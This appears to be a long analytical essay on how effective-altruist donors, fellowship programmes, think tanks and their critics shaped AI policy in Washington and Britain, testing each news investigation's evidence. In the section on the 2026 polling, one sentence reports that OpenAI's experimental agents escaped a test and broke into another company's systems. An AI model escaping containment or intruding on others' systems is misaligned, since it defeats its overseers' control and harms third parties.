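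A programme can also attract believers through where it advertises, without screening for them. An effective altruist website lists the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under global catastrophic risks. Binghamton, a public university in New York State, advertises it to students and recent graduates in general, so at least some applicants now come from outside the movement.

### From donor to licence

Most of Bordelon's evidence is public or on the record, including Horizon's biographies of its fellows, Open Philanthropy's grants, photographs from a closed Senate meeting and an email whose contents RAND confirmed. The main critics gave their names. Deborah Raji of Berkeley and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University are AI researchers who want policy to deal with present harms, and Venkatasubramanian helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Tim Stretton works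 for the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, and David Skaggs, a former congressman, chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics. The unnamed speakers are mostly spokespeople for senators and committees. However, Bordelon quotes no fellows and nobody who had seen a fellow change a bill.

The argument runs from a donor's grant to the profits of AI companies, and the evidence gets weaker along the way.

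| Step | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy paid for the fellowship | Documented | Grant of nearly $3 million, confirmed by Levine |
| Fellows joined important offices | Documented | Horizon's website and the offices' own statements |
| Fellows advised on AI policy | Partly documented | A job description, photographs and some offices' accounts |
| Their advice produced licensing proposals | Inferred | A fellow worked for one of the sponsors |
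| Licensing would help OpenAI and Anthropic | Disputed | Raji and Venkatasubramanian disagree with Levine |
| The funder wanted that result | Inferred, and denied | Investments, board seats and family ties |

On the third step, an Open Philanthropy web page listed "drafting legislation" among fellows' duties, and at least two fellows attended the closed Senate meeting. Bordelon had to ask the offices for more detail. Heinrich's spokesperson said the fellow always worked under senior staff. Young's office said its fellow worked on biosecurity and had "limited involvement in AI policymaking". An aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on a law about computer chips and had since joined the permanent staff. Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan. The answers suggest that fellows did very different jobs, though politicians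 have reason to play down outside help.

Even if Blumenthal's fellow did work on the plan, the idea of licensing had another obvious source. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a Senate panel that Blumenthal chaired and on which Josh Hawley, the plan's co-author, was the senior Republican. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress wants to regulate AI. Big Tech is eager to help* (2023), Altman suggested safety requirements that could include government licensing or registration. A fellow might still have shaped the details, such as which models would need a licence, but Bordelon cited no drafts from Blumenthal's office that showed this.

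The RAND email is better evidence that someone at a funded institution promoted licensing. On 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND researcher and well-known effective altruist, sent a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, which the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar set up. Alstott wrote that about 40 congressional staffers from both parties had already received it, and asked recipients to keep the document and its authorship off the public internet. RAND explained that the document was not yet final.

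Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for work on AI risk that same month. A detailed proposal had already gone to 40 staffers, so work on it probably began before the grant. The grant may therefore have followed Alstott's views rather than produced them.

Bordelon's evidence of ties between Open Philanthropy and AI companies is solid. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy sat on its board, and Holden Karnofsky was married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Levine responded that Open Philanthropy received no equity for its $30 million grant to OpenAI and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz pledged to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy.

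Stretton argued that fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their backers have policy interests, and Skaggs wanted full disclosure of where they came from. Both objections hold even if nobody acted on the conflict of interest. But a critic who claims that the funder spread fear of AI to enrich these companies would need evidence of motive. The timing is little evidence of that, because Karnofsky announced the funder's plan to build the field in 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded.

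### Who would gain from licensing

Raji argued that a licensing system would entrench the leading firms because only some companies could meet its demands. Levine replied that rules for frontier models, the most powerful ones, would burden only companies with vast resources, and that start-ups and independent researchers would gain an advantage because their less dangerous systems would not need a licence. Bordelon wrote that many AI experts dispute this, but quoted only one, Venkatasubramanian. Some effective altruists who discussed the article online thought Levine's argument deserved a proper answer. Others thought it reasonable to raise the funder's ties to Anthropic.

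Raji and Levine were describing different laws. Suppose a licence costs $5 million a year. That is 0.5% of the budget of a company that spends $1 billion a year on its models, but 25% of the budget of a start-up that spends $20 million. If every developer needs a licence, Raji is right. If only models that cost more than $100 million to train need one, the start-up pays nothing, as Levine said, until it tries to build a model that can compete with the leaders. Raji's objection would then apply, though the start-up would need a much larger budget by that point anyway.

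The companies also disagreed about licensing. Altman had asked for it, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners", even though licensing would benefit his own company.

### RAND and Biden's executive order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Among other things, it required companies to tell the government about their most powerful models and the results of safety tests. In December Bordelon reported that RAND had played a key role in drafting the order. Best of AI's *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role*, a summary of the article, attributes this claim to an AI researcher and a recording of an internal RAND meeting.

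At an internal meeting that October, RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, said its analyses had informed new export controls and an executive action due the following week. Bordelon reported that Alstott and other RAND staff supplied substantial written drafts, particularly for the section with the reporting rules. RAND described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. The unnamed researcher told Bordelon that RAND had gone beyond technical help and become an "influence operation", a phrase that the conservative website Liberty Nation repeated.

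This is the strongest evidence of influence in the Politico series, because it includes written drafts and an unguarded remark by the organisation's head. It does not show whose ideas the drafts contained. Matheny and Alstott had both worked in the Biden White House, so former colleagues might have asked them to write up a policy that officials already wanted. Senator Ted Cruz later pointed out, in a letter on the Senate Commerce Committee's website (2024), that the order included all six recommendations a RAND official had made to Congress in September 2023. But someone helping with the order six weeks before it was signed could well have known what it would contain.

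The donor's role is harder to establish. Besides the $5.5 million for AI, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10 million in May 2023 for biosecurity. It also gave $10.5 million for Matheny to spend as he chose. According to Open Philanthropy, he divided that money among a technology policy training programme, RAND's graduate school, a centre for China studies and a research fund. RAND told Bordelon that its rules prevent funders from influencing its analysis.

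In *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, Schreckinger (2023) interviewed Bordelon about this arrangement. As Bordelon understood it, Open Philanthropy often attached few conditions beyond naming a subject. These terms give a donor little control over a report's conclusions, but a donor who picks a leader with similar priorities doesn't need much. The donor can influence policy by funding a larger staff for people who already agree.

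Bordelon also told Schreckinger that some RAND employees had voiced concern about the movement's influence there, and that people at other think tanks were reluctant to criticise the emphasis on existential risk publicly because its funder was so generous. This bears on the narrowing claim because debate narrows if researchers keep quiet about other problems to stay in a funder's favour, even if no one has forbidden anything. Bordelon did not say how many people had told him this, or name a project that anyone had dropped.

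The order is weak evidence of narrowing, because it also dealt with discrimination, workers and privacy. Offices that hosted funded fellows were also not always sympathetic to AI safety research. The House Science Committee had a Horizon fellow in October 2023, yet two months later its leaders complained to the government's standards agency about AI safety research. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* reported that they objected to speculative claims without evidence and to studies that nobody could reproduce, and that they cited a RAND report.

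### The Future of Life Institute's money

Bordelon (2024), in *The little-known AI group that got $660 million*, reported that the Future of Life Institute had $2.4 million at the start of 2021, a few months before Buterin gave it $665 million. The institute had mentioned the gift in a European Union transparency filing that few people noticed.

The institute had spent only a fraction of the gift, mostly on grants to AI safety researchers and to groups that favoured strict rules. It had moved most of the rest into asset-managing nonprofits and into a donor-advised fund, an account from which a donor can recommend grants later. In 2023 it spent $180,000 on lobbying Congress, about 0.03% of the gift. Its spokesperson said its charitable status limited such spending to $1 million a year.

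Grants can bring access in other ways. The Future of Life Institute had funded four groups that were advising the new US AI Safety Institute, and its president, Max Tegmark, had testified at a Senate forum. Bordelon also wrote that its lobbyists helped get rules on general-purpose models into the European Union's AI Act, but he gave no evidence for this. The Future of Life Institute called its efforts modest next to the technology industry's lobbying. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million lobbying the federal government in 2022.

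### The Washington Examiner on Horizon

By 2025 the argument in Washington had moved from licences to whether American companies should sell advanced chips to China. National security hawks and many effective altruists supported export controls. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* applied Bordelon's approach to this dispute. The conservative newspaper reported that Horizon had started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, received $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023, and placed fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices.

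Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a grants database page based on tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to the institute from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave 39%. Another 47% came from the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on gifts from donors the filings don't name, so the couple's share could be far higher. Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked for that share in 2023.

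The Examiner's evidence about the fellows' work comes mostly from Horizon itself. Horizon wrote in one profile that a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee had supported export controls, and in another that a fellow at the Commerce Department's export office had researched whether controls could reduce combined risks from AI and biology. These profiles are better evidence for the third step than anything Bordelon had, because they describe actual tasks. But they don't show that either office changed its position, and an office that enforces export controls would have a use for research on them no matter who did it.

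The newspaper also pointed to Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American buyers of top-end chips priority over foreign ones, and senators later added it to their defence bill. Banks's office didn't answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped. While the fellow was there, the office also worked with the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren on letters about Nvidia's business in China. The newspaper didn't report what Banks thought about chip exports before the fellow arrived. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and that hosts fully direct the fellows' work, and a person close to it said some fellows were sceptical of export controls and of effective altruism.

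A second investigation obtained documents but made a weaker case than the first. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used public-records requests to show that Matheny, while at the White House, had hired Ben Buchanan from CSET under the 1970 Act. Buchanan later helped design limits on chip exports to China, which Anthropic supported. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021.

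But the documents show that the government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's pay every month, so Open Philanthropy wasn't paying for his White House job. Open Philanthropy also gave CSET the first $55 million before Anthropic existed. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The Examiner acknowledged that the links did not prove CSET or its donors had dictated anyone's views, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

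### Fellows with other patrons

Outsiders were paying government staff long before Horizon opened. In December 2022 Politico's Alex Thompson reported that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was helping to fund dozens of jobs in the Biden administration. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to the White House about the arrangement, which he described as indirect. Schmidt's company reportedly could not pay for the posts under the 1970 Act, so it contributed to a programme run by the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that could. Venkatasubramanian told Bordelon that Open Philanthropy was using "the same playbook".

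Seven weeks after the Horizon article, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) reported on six new AI fellows in Senate offices. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which has sent scientists to Congress and federal agencies for 50 years, ran the programme. About 35% of its funding came from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising Microsoft and OpenAI, had proposed the idea to the head of AAAS over dinner in July, and the fellows were at work by October. The companies and AAAS said no company had chosen the fellows or their offices.

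| Programme | Main sources of money | Placements |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Open Philanthropy at first, then 11 recorded funders | More than a dozen AI fellows in October 2023 |
| AAAS rapid response group | Five technology companies (about 35%), foundations, nonprofits and individuals | Six Senate fellows in 2023 |
| TechCongress | The LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman at first, later foundations such as Knight and Ford | Nearly 100 fellows by December 2023 |
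| Federation of American Scientists | Schmidt's company, among others | Science and technology posts in the Biden administration |

Horizon had contributed $150,000 to the AAAS programme, so the two supposed rivals were financially linked. Heinrich and Rounds each had fellows from both programmes. If either senator had then supported licensing, a reporter could not have traced the decision to one funder from the staff list alone.

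Stretton criticised both programmes, but the companies' conflict of interest was more direct because they were helping to pay people to advise on rules for their own products. Open Philanthropy's commercial interest depended on investments and personal ties, and its main interest was a policy goal it had announced publicly. An office with a fellow from either programme would still get advice from someone whose funder cared about the outcome.

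Congress has few other places to get such advice. It closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and staff budgets have been tight. TechCongress's founder, Travis Moore, told Bordelon about struggling with a cybersecurity bill as a congressional aide. Nobody in Congress could answer Moore's questions, so Moore went to a big technology company and felt deeply uncomfortable about it. Zwetsloot defended Horizon on similar grounds, saying that offices need their own experts so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower them.

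Removing Horizon's fellows wouldn't necessarily make an office independent, because it might then rely more on lobbyists or industry-funded trips. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that a technology industry nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from companies including Google and Nvidia, which wanted Congress to override state AI laws. An estimate of a fellow's influence should compare the fellow with whoever would otherwise have advised the office.

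### How the claims hardened

Bordelon's headline already went further than the article, since a dozen or so fellows cannot be said to have taken over Washington. Four days later, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence" and that its fellows were directly influencing AI policy. Bordelon had shown only that fellows were in a position to influence policy, and had quoted Venkatasubramanian calling the arrangement "kind of hidden". It is fair to complain that the funding was obscure to most people in Washington, but it was not covert, since many of the fellows' names and posts came from Horizon's public website.

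The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington* changed Raji's warning more. She had worried that experts funded by Open Philanthropy could help entrench big companies by promoting licences. The article attributed to her the claim that Open Philanthropy was promoting licences because they would entrench companies in its network, which is an accusation about motive rather than a prediction about the policy's effects.

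Outlets with opposite politics took up the story. TYT (2023), a left-wing online news show, presented it as billionaires shaping policy. The conservative Daily Caller News Foundation called the funder "left-wing" and its network "vast". After the RAND article, The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* described Biden's order as "heavily shaped" by RAND and left out RAND's more modest account.

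Cruz used the reporting as grounds for an official inquiry. In a July 2024 letter to the Commerce Department (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he cited Politico and the New York Post and concluded that large AI companies were influencing the administration "from the inside". By September he was calling Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI. He had the relationship backwards, because neither company controlled Open Philanthropy, and its main donor had invested in Anthropic.

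Repetition also made the evidence look more plentiful than it was. The Examiner's 2025 article reused Stretton's 2023 remark that the AI industry was inserting staff into Congress, and repeated Bordelon's mistake about the 1970 Act. Someone who read Fortune, Cruz's letters and the Examiner might think the claim had three independent sources, when all three had taken it largely from one reporter.

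### What happened after the warnings

Congress never adopted the Blumenthal–Hawley licensing plan. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reported in 2024 that a campaign led by IBM and Meta, with help from Nvidia and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had made important lawmakers less worried about AI. Representative Ted Lieu, who had said in 2023 that he was "freaked out" by the most advanced models, was now unconvinced that Congress had to crack down on them. That September, lobbyists and lawmakers credited the industry's campaign for the lack of progress on any AI regulation, according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*.

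The predicted influence was therefore weaker than Bordelon's headline implied, at least on legislation. Fellows might still have kept a proposal alive for a few months longer, or improved a bill that later failed. Venkatasubramanian had also warned that Congress might give AI only one period of serious attention and waste it on speculative dangers. Congress passed no broad rules on bias and privacy, but it passed none on extinction risk either, and the people involved attributed this to industry lobbyists rather than to Horizon.

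RAND's contribution to policy didn't last long in its original form. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and his administration later rescinded the chip rule that the Examiner had linked to Buchanan. In June 2026, however, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary government reviews of advanced models before release (Hecht, Barron and Teo 2026, in *AI*). The AI safety community had wanted pre-release tests for years, but models had also become far more capable by then, which gave the government its own reason to examine them. The order is therefore poor evidence for the influence of any particular fellow.

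The companies that critics expected to benefit together are now political opponents. Molly White, who writes a newsletter on the technology industry, describes OpenAI as opposing regulation while Anthropic campaigns for stricter rules, each with its own allied political action committees. A fellow who helps write a safety law may now please one company and annoy the other. White thinks both companies are trying to shape regulation to suit themselves.

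Horizon has grown to more than 100 fellows and alumni, and says over 90% of the alumni took full-time jobs in policy or government after their fellowships. Some alumni now draw a government salary, so a search for officials paid by outside organizations would miss them.

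## Reporting on universities and the British government

Horizon fellows have usually chosen a career in technology policy before they reach Washington. Nitasha Tiku of the Washington Post looked at an earlier stage, when students decide to work on AI safety. In *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023, reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News), she reported that AI safety clubs had appeared on about 20 American and European campuses in a year and a half. Many of the clubs' leaders were students on a new Open Philanthropy fellowship.

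### The Stanford club

Tiku focuses on two Stanford teachers and one student. Paul Edwards, who had spent decades studying nuclear war and climate change, and Steve Luby, an epidemiologist, taught a first-year class on preventing human extinction. Edwards began working on the class in 2018, expecting students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons. He soon found that some cared more about AI becoming as intelligent as people and wiping them out. Open Philanthropy gave the two teachers more than $1.5 million to launch the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative, which supports student research, holds an annual conference and sponsors a student group.

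The student, Gabriel Mukobi, cared about animal welfare at the time and found the extinction argument hard to believe when he first heard it. He joined Stanford's effective altruism club, watched AI improve quickly in 2022, and that summer announced a new group, Stanford AI Alignment. He published a plan to recruit broadly and "funnel" the most promising students onwards, while avoiding "targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". His email advertising the group's for-credit seminar offered free bubble tea and didn't mention effective altruism. About 100 students had completed the group's discussion courses by the time Tiku wrote.

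An undergraduate leader on the fellowship could earn up to $80,000 a year, plus $14,500 towards health insurance. The group could get up to $100,000 a year for expenses. Tiku also wrote that Open Philanthropy had put nearly half a billion dollars into a "pipeline of talent", which included think tanks, prizes and research funding.

An Open Philanthropy employee responded in the comments on a forum post, *Washington Post article about EA university groups*. The employee wrote that the half billion was a fair total for eight years of spending on AI, but that less than 5% of it, or under $25 million, had gone to student groups and courses. The $80,000 was for someone who took a year off to organise full-time in an expensive city, and most organisations got far less. One typical group spent about $7,500, made up of $2,800 on food, $1,500 on books, $200 on software and $3,000 on a retreat. Tiku's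 figures were accurate, but readers could easily have overestimated how much money reached students.

The article documents a plan to influence careers and the money behind it, but has much less on whether the plan worked. Tiku traces only Mukobi's change of mind in detail. It began in a club and continued as he watched the technology advance, and she doesn't suggest that anyone paid him to change it. Edwards's views don't fit the criticism that grants buy agreement. He helped run an initiative that Open Philanthropy paid for, yet told Tiku that an AI takeover of the world's computers was "not happening" and that climate change was the bigger danger. He also complained that the online forums bypassed expert review.

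### A meeting at Penn

In April 2026, the University of Pennsylvania's student magazine, 34th Street Magazine, published *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time*. Its reporter attended the first general meeting of a revived effective altruism club, where the president, Hazem Hassan, said that the $40,000 it cost to train one guide dog could pay for surgery to save 2,000 people in Africa from blindness.

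Hassan was by then considering a career in AI safety, and the club's previous organisers had all graduated or taken leave "to do AI safety". So the meeting looks like an example of what Gleiberman described, in which people hear about poverty first and are eventually led to AI. But guide dogs are also an easier way to explain cost-effectiveness to strangers. An observer at one meeting can't tell which reason mattered, and would learn more by finding out what the audience was doing two years later.

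The interviews show more clearly how people were recruited. Hassan discovered effective altruism at school in Egypt, and arrived at Penn to find the club's online chat empty. He was deeply impressed by a forecasting study in which even sceptical forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 7.6%. The feature mentions no grant to his club. Evan Osgood, by contrast, attended the Atlas Fellowship, the donor-funded summer programme for teenagers, where alignment researchers convinced him that the problem was serious. He now researches attacks against language models. Samuel Ratnam also attended Atlas, and said another funded programme, Non-Trivial, won him over. He said Non-Trivial's worksheets felt as if they "indoctrinate you into an ideology", and he later returned to help teach the programme.

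Money mattered to Osgood and Ratnam mainly because it paid for the place where someone persuaded them. Paying students to take up a subject they doubt is different, though a donor might be equally pleased with either result.

The feature also describes people whom the funding failed to keep in the movement. Crystal Lin, a former co-president of the effective altruism club at the University of Toronto, got "a bunch of grant money" and mentors from the Centre for Effective Altruism. She quit because she disliked feeling "instrumental". A woman the magazine calls Alice also attended Atlas. On the last night, an instructor took her aside to argue that biology might explain why men did better in logical work, and she cried. She now runs advocacy projects for minority students and largely avoids the movement.

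Atlas would make a good test of how much recruitment depends on money, because in 2022 it chose 100 teenagers from more than 4,000 applicants. A researcher could compare the 100 winners with the 100 runners-up, since both groups were interested enough to apply. If, hypothetically, 30 winners and 20 runners-up were working on AI safety five years later, the programme would have brought about 10 people into the field, and the other 20 winners would probably have entered it anyway. Neither Tiku nor the student magazine had such a comparison. Both started mostly with people already in or around the clubs, so they were likely to miss students who took a free book and never came back.

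### Sunak's change of direction

Laurie Clarke's Politico article of 14 September 2023, *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*, linked the British prime minister's new interest in AI safety to effective altruism. It appeared a month before Bordelon's article on Congress.

British policy did change quickly. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) trace the change in *From Turing to Tomorrow*. They work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank in the field whose influence is in question, but most of their dates come from public documents.

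| 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March | A government white paper calls specific rules for large AI models "premature" |
| Spring | Sunak's government announces £100 million for a taskforce, partly to encourage the adoption of AI |
| May | The heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI discuss existential risk with Sunak and suggest that Britain lead a summit |
| June | Sunak announces the summit and appoints the investor Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce, which turns towards safety |
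| September | The taskforce names its advisers and becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce |
| November | The summit takes place at Bletchley Park, and the taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute |

Many of the ties are easy to check because Hogarth published a list of advisers and partners a week before Clarke's article. According to the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the advisers included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher, was helping to plan the research. Partners included ARC's evaluation team, Redwood Research and Jeff Alstott's group at RAND. Alstott had sent the licensing proposal to congressional staff that April. Some of the taskforce's new employees had come from Redwood and other safety groups.

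This is stronger evidence of access than Bordelon had for most of the fellows he reported on, since the government itself announced who was advising it and on what. Three of the seven advisers it named were national security officials, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and another was a family doctor.

Six weeks later, the journalistic nonprofit The Citizens (2023) examined the members' connections in a report on the summit and called the group "riddled with conflicts of interest". Christiano was working for OpenAI, serving as a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and living with Karnofsky when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Krueger had received five grants totalling $2.34 million from effective altruist funders. The newspaper version, Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), described this as money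 he had "personally received", though grants to an academic usually also pay for students and equipment. The department didn't respond to Byline Times. Its published policy required members to follow its usual rules on conflicts of interest.

The Citizens discussed four of the nine advisers and researchers on the September list, and only Christiano and Krueger had ties to effective altruism. Its complaints about the other two, Bengio and Matt Clifford, who represented Sunak in preparing the summit, concerned technology companies. Google had given money to Bengio's institute, and two founders of DeepMind had invested in Clifford's firm. Counting all four as evidence of philanthropic donors' influence would confuse those donors' interests with the technology companies'.

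The timing weakens the claim that the funded researchers caused the change. Sunak had announced the summit and chosen Hogarth by June, but Christiano and Krueger appear on a list from September. They may have given informal advice earlier, but ChatGPT's success, two open letters about AI's dangers, and the company heads' meeting with Sunak are other obvious causes. Hogarth had signed the first letter and written publicly that people could slow the race to build such systems, so Sunak's office probably knew his views when he was chosen. Clifford, who according to Time helped design the taskforce that spring, wanted to connect the government with the leading AI companies. On this evidence, the companies had more direct access to the prime minister than any foundation did.

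Donors could still have made the new policy easier to carry out. By the time Sunak wanted people who could test advanced models for dangerous abilities, philanthropy had already paid for some of the few groups that knew how. Donors would then have influenced how the government acted, even if the decision to act came from elsewhere.

### The officials' answer and the institute's later history

A week after the summit, Clifford and the senior civil servant Emran Mian answered MPs' questions. The transcript is the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). Mian thought press reports had "massively oversold" the division between groups worried about present harms and those worried about extinction. Clifford said that he considered bias a safety risk and that the summit had discussed it. Researchers had shown delegates a model that gave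 less ambitious advice to people who seemed working class.

Their answer disproves the strongest version of the criticism, that the organisers kept present harms off the agenda. But Clifford also acknowledged that the summit had concentrated on catastrophic risk, which is consistent with a milder version. Neither man said who had chosen that emphasis, and both were defending their own work.

The institute outlasted Sunak's government and is now called the AI Security Institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies. Even if effective altruists captured British AI policy in 2023, the institute they got has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so it depends on the companies' goodwill. In September 2026 the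 White House asked the leading companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and the institute regained access only after 17 days.

Sunak sought official advice in 2025 on a paid post as a senior adviser to Anthropic, one of those companies, according to ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025). Clifford later joined the company too, and openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s sovereign AI* attacked his move. A job taken years later is poor evidence of anyone's motives in 2023, but it gives critics a good reason to ask about company influence as well as philanthropy.

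### When two sources are partly one

Tiku's article and the Princeton study agree on a great deal, including the importance of forums, campus groups and donors' money. The two are not entirely independent, because Tiku quoted Ahmed, who later told Overthink that the Post's journalism was "partially inspired by our work".

A second report adds more support for a claim if it is independent than if it repeats the first. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and that an investigator would report it 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. After one report, the reader should be 80% confident in the claim. A second, independent report should raise that to about 94%, but if the second investigator just repeated the first, it should stay at 80%.

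Tiku found Mukobi's emails, interviewed the Stanford teachers and obtained the fellowship's terms, so her reporting is independent evidence on those points. It is less independent on the general picture of a community that spreads its ideas through social ties, for which she quoted Ahmed. If scholars suggest where a reporter should look, both may also overlook the same things, such as students who reached similar views without joining a club.

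Other works in this literature are similarly connected. Bordelon's Washington series cited Tiku's article, so a little of the Princeton team's thinking may have reached Politico through the Post. Ahmed told Overthink that Gleiberman's distinction between public-facing and core effective altruism had influenced her view of the movement, so her later remarks on the subject add little independent support to Gleiberman's theory.

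In Britain, The Citizens linked to Clarke's article, and Byline Times referred readers to it for more on ARC. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* cited Clarke for the claim that fears about existential risk had often eclipsed the harms of corporate control over AI. An article about one prime minister's plans can't support much of such a broad claim about policy fights. Even Ritchie and colleagues, who take the other side of the argument, relied on a journalist, Vincent Manancourt, for their account of the May meeting with Sunak.

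None of this is improper, and most of the borrowers cited their sources. But confirmation is more useful when it comes from people who had a reason to disagree. Open Philanthropy would have gained from showing that Tiku's half-billion figure was wrong, but its employee accepted it.

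## Investigations by political opponents and other interested parties

Opponents of the donors who fund AI safety have the best reason to examine the donors' records, but also a reason to make them sound worse than they are. Since late 2025, such opponents have used the funding of AI safety to attack the field politically, and the field's allies have begun to investigate them in return. A tax filing can be accurate even if the person citing it has a stake in the outcome, but that stake makes it worth asking whether the investigators disclose who pays them, use records that readers can check, consider other explanations, and print replies from the people they accuse.

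### Sacks's "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, at the time President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires and the groups they fund had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. In *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, the Fortune reporter Roytburg (2025) set out Sacks's evidence, mainly Weiss-Blatt's tally of the donors' spending and an opinion poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% of Americans.

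The tally shows that donors spent money and the poll shows that many Americans dislike AI, but neither links the spending to the dislike. China and the United States also differ in their press, politics and recent economic growth. If the donors' money explains the gap in attitudes, people in rich countries where these donors spend little should like AI about as much as the Chinese do. Sacks compared only two countries, so his figures can't test this. Some of the billion also paid for technical research that most voters have never heard of.

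Roytburg printed two replies. Open Philanthropy said that AI could speed up science but also posed unprecedented risks, and that it supported nonpartisan work on them. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a newsletter about effective altruism, answered that most people did not share the donors' fears about AI. They worried about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, he said, whereas a successful campaign about extinction should have made them worry about extinction.

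That answer was good in 2025 but is weaker now. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a September 2026 poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". But by then the public had heard warnings from the heads of AI companies, and OpenAI had admitted that its experimental agents had escaped a test and broken into another company's systems. The poll can't separate the effect of these events from that of donors' grants.

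Sacks, who has long opposed regulating AI, has a stake of his own as the founder of the venture capital firm Craft Ventures. In *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, Hashim (2026) reports that a Utah company filing lists two Craft executives among the three directors of Innovation Council Action, a political group that favours the AI industry. The group had planned to spend more than $100 million on Republicans in the 2026 midterm elections, according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*. Transformer gets most of its money, indirectly, from the donors Sacks attacked, but the filing is public and can be checked.

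The dispute intensified sharply after 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about AI. Fortune (2026) reported that within about 48 hours Senator Ted Cruz, until then a critic of Open Philanthropy, had called the risk "scary as hell". Trump instead wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, which he said pleased only China. On 17 September, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) linked organisations that warn about AI to Anthropic's allies, and longer investigations followed.

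### From shared careers to a coordinated campaign

The Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against online censorship, published *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) four days after Crozier's article. The report argues that people who once tried to police speech on social media are moving into AI safety, where they could gain control over what AI systems tell people. In its account, companies commission evaluations, safety groups publicise alarming incidents, philanthropists subsidise journalists who cover them, and the resulting fear gives the evaluators more power.

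Its main example is Aviv Ovadya, who in 2021 sent Facebook's Oversight Board some ideas for handling Donald Trump's account. They included holding posts back for seven days and requiring people to pass a comprehension test before seeing content that broke the rules. In May 2023 OpenAI put Ovadya on a committee advising on ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in public participation in setting AI rules. The foundation links to both documents. It writes that Ovadya had lobbied for censorship of Trump, but it also summarizes the ideas as alternatives to simply restoring or banning the account. Facebook had already suspended Trump, so some of the ideas would have let him post again.

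The example has little to do with philanthropy, because the grants came from OpenAI. It also has an ordinary explanation, since someone who has spent years working on how companies should govern speech is an obvious person to ask about chatbots.

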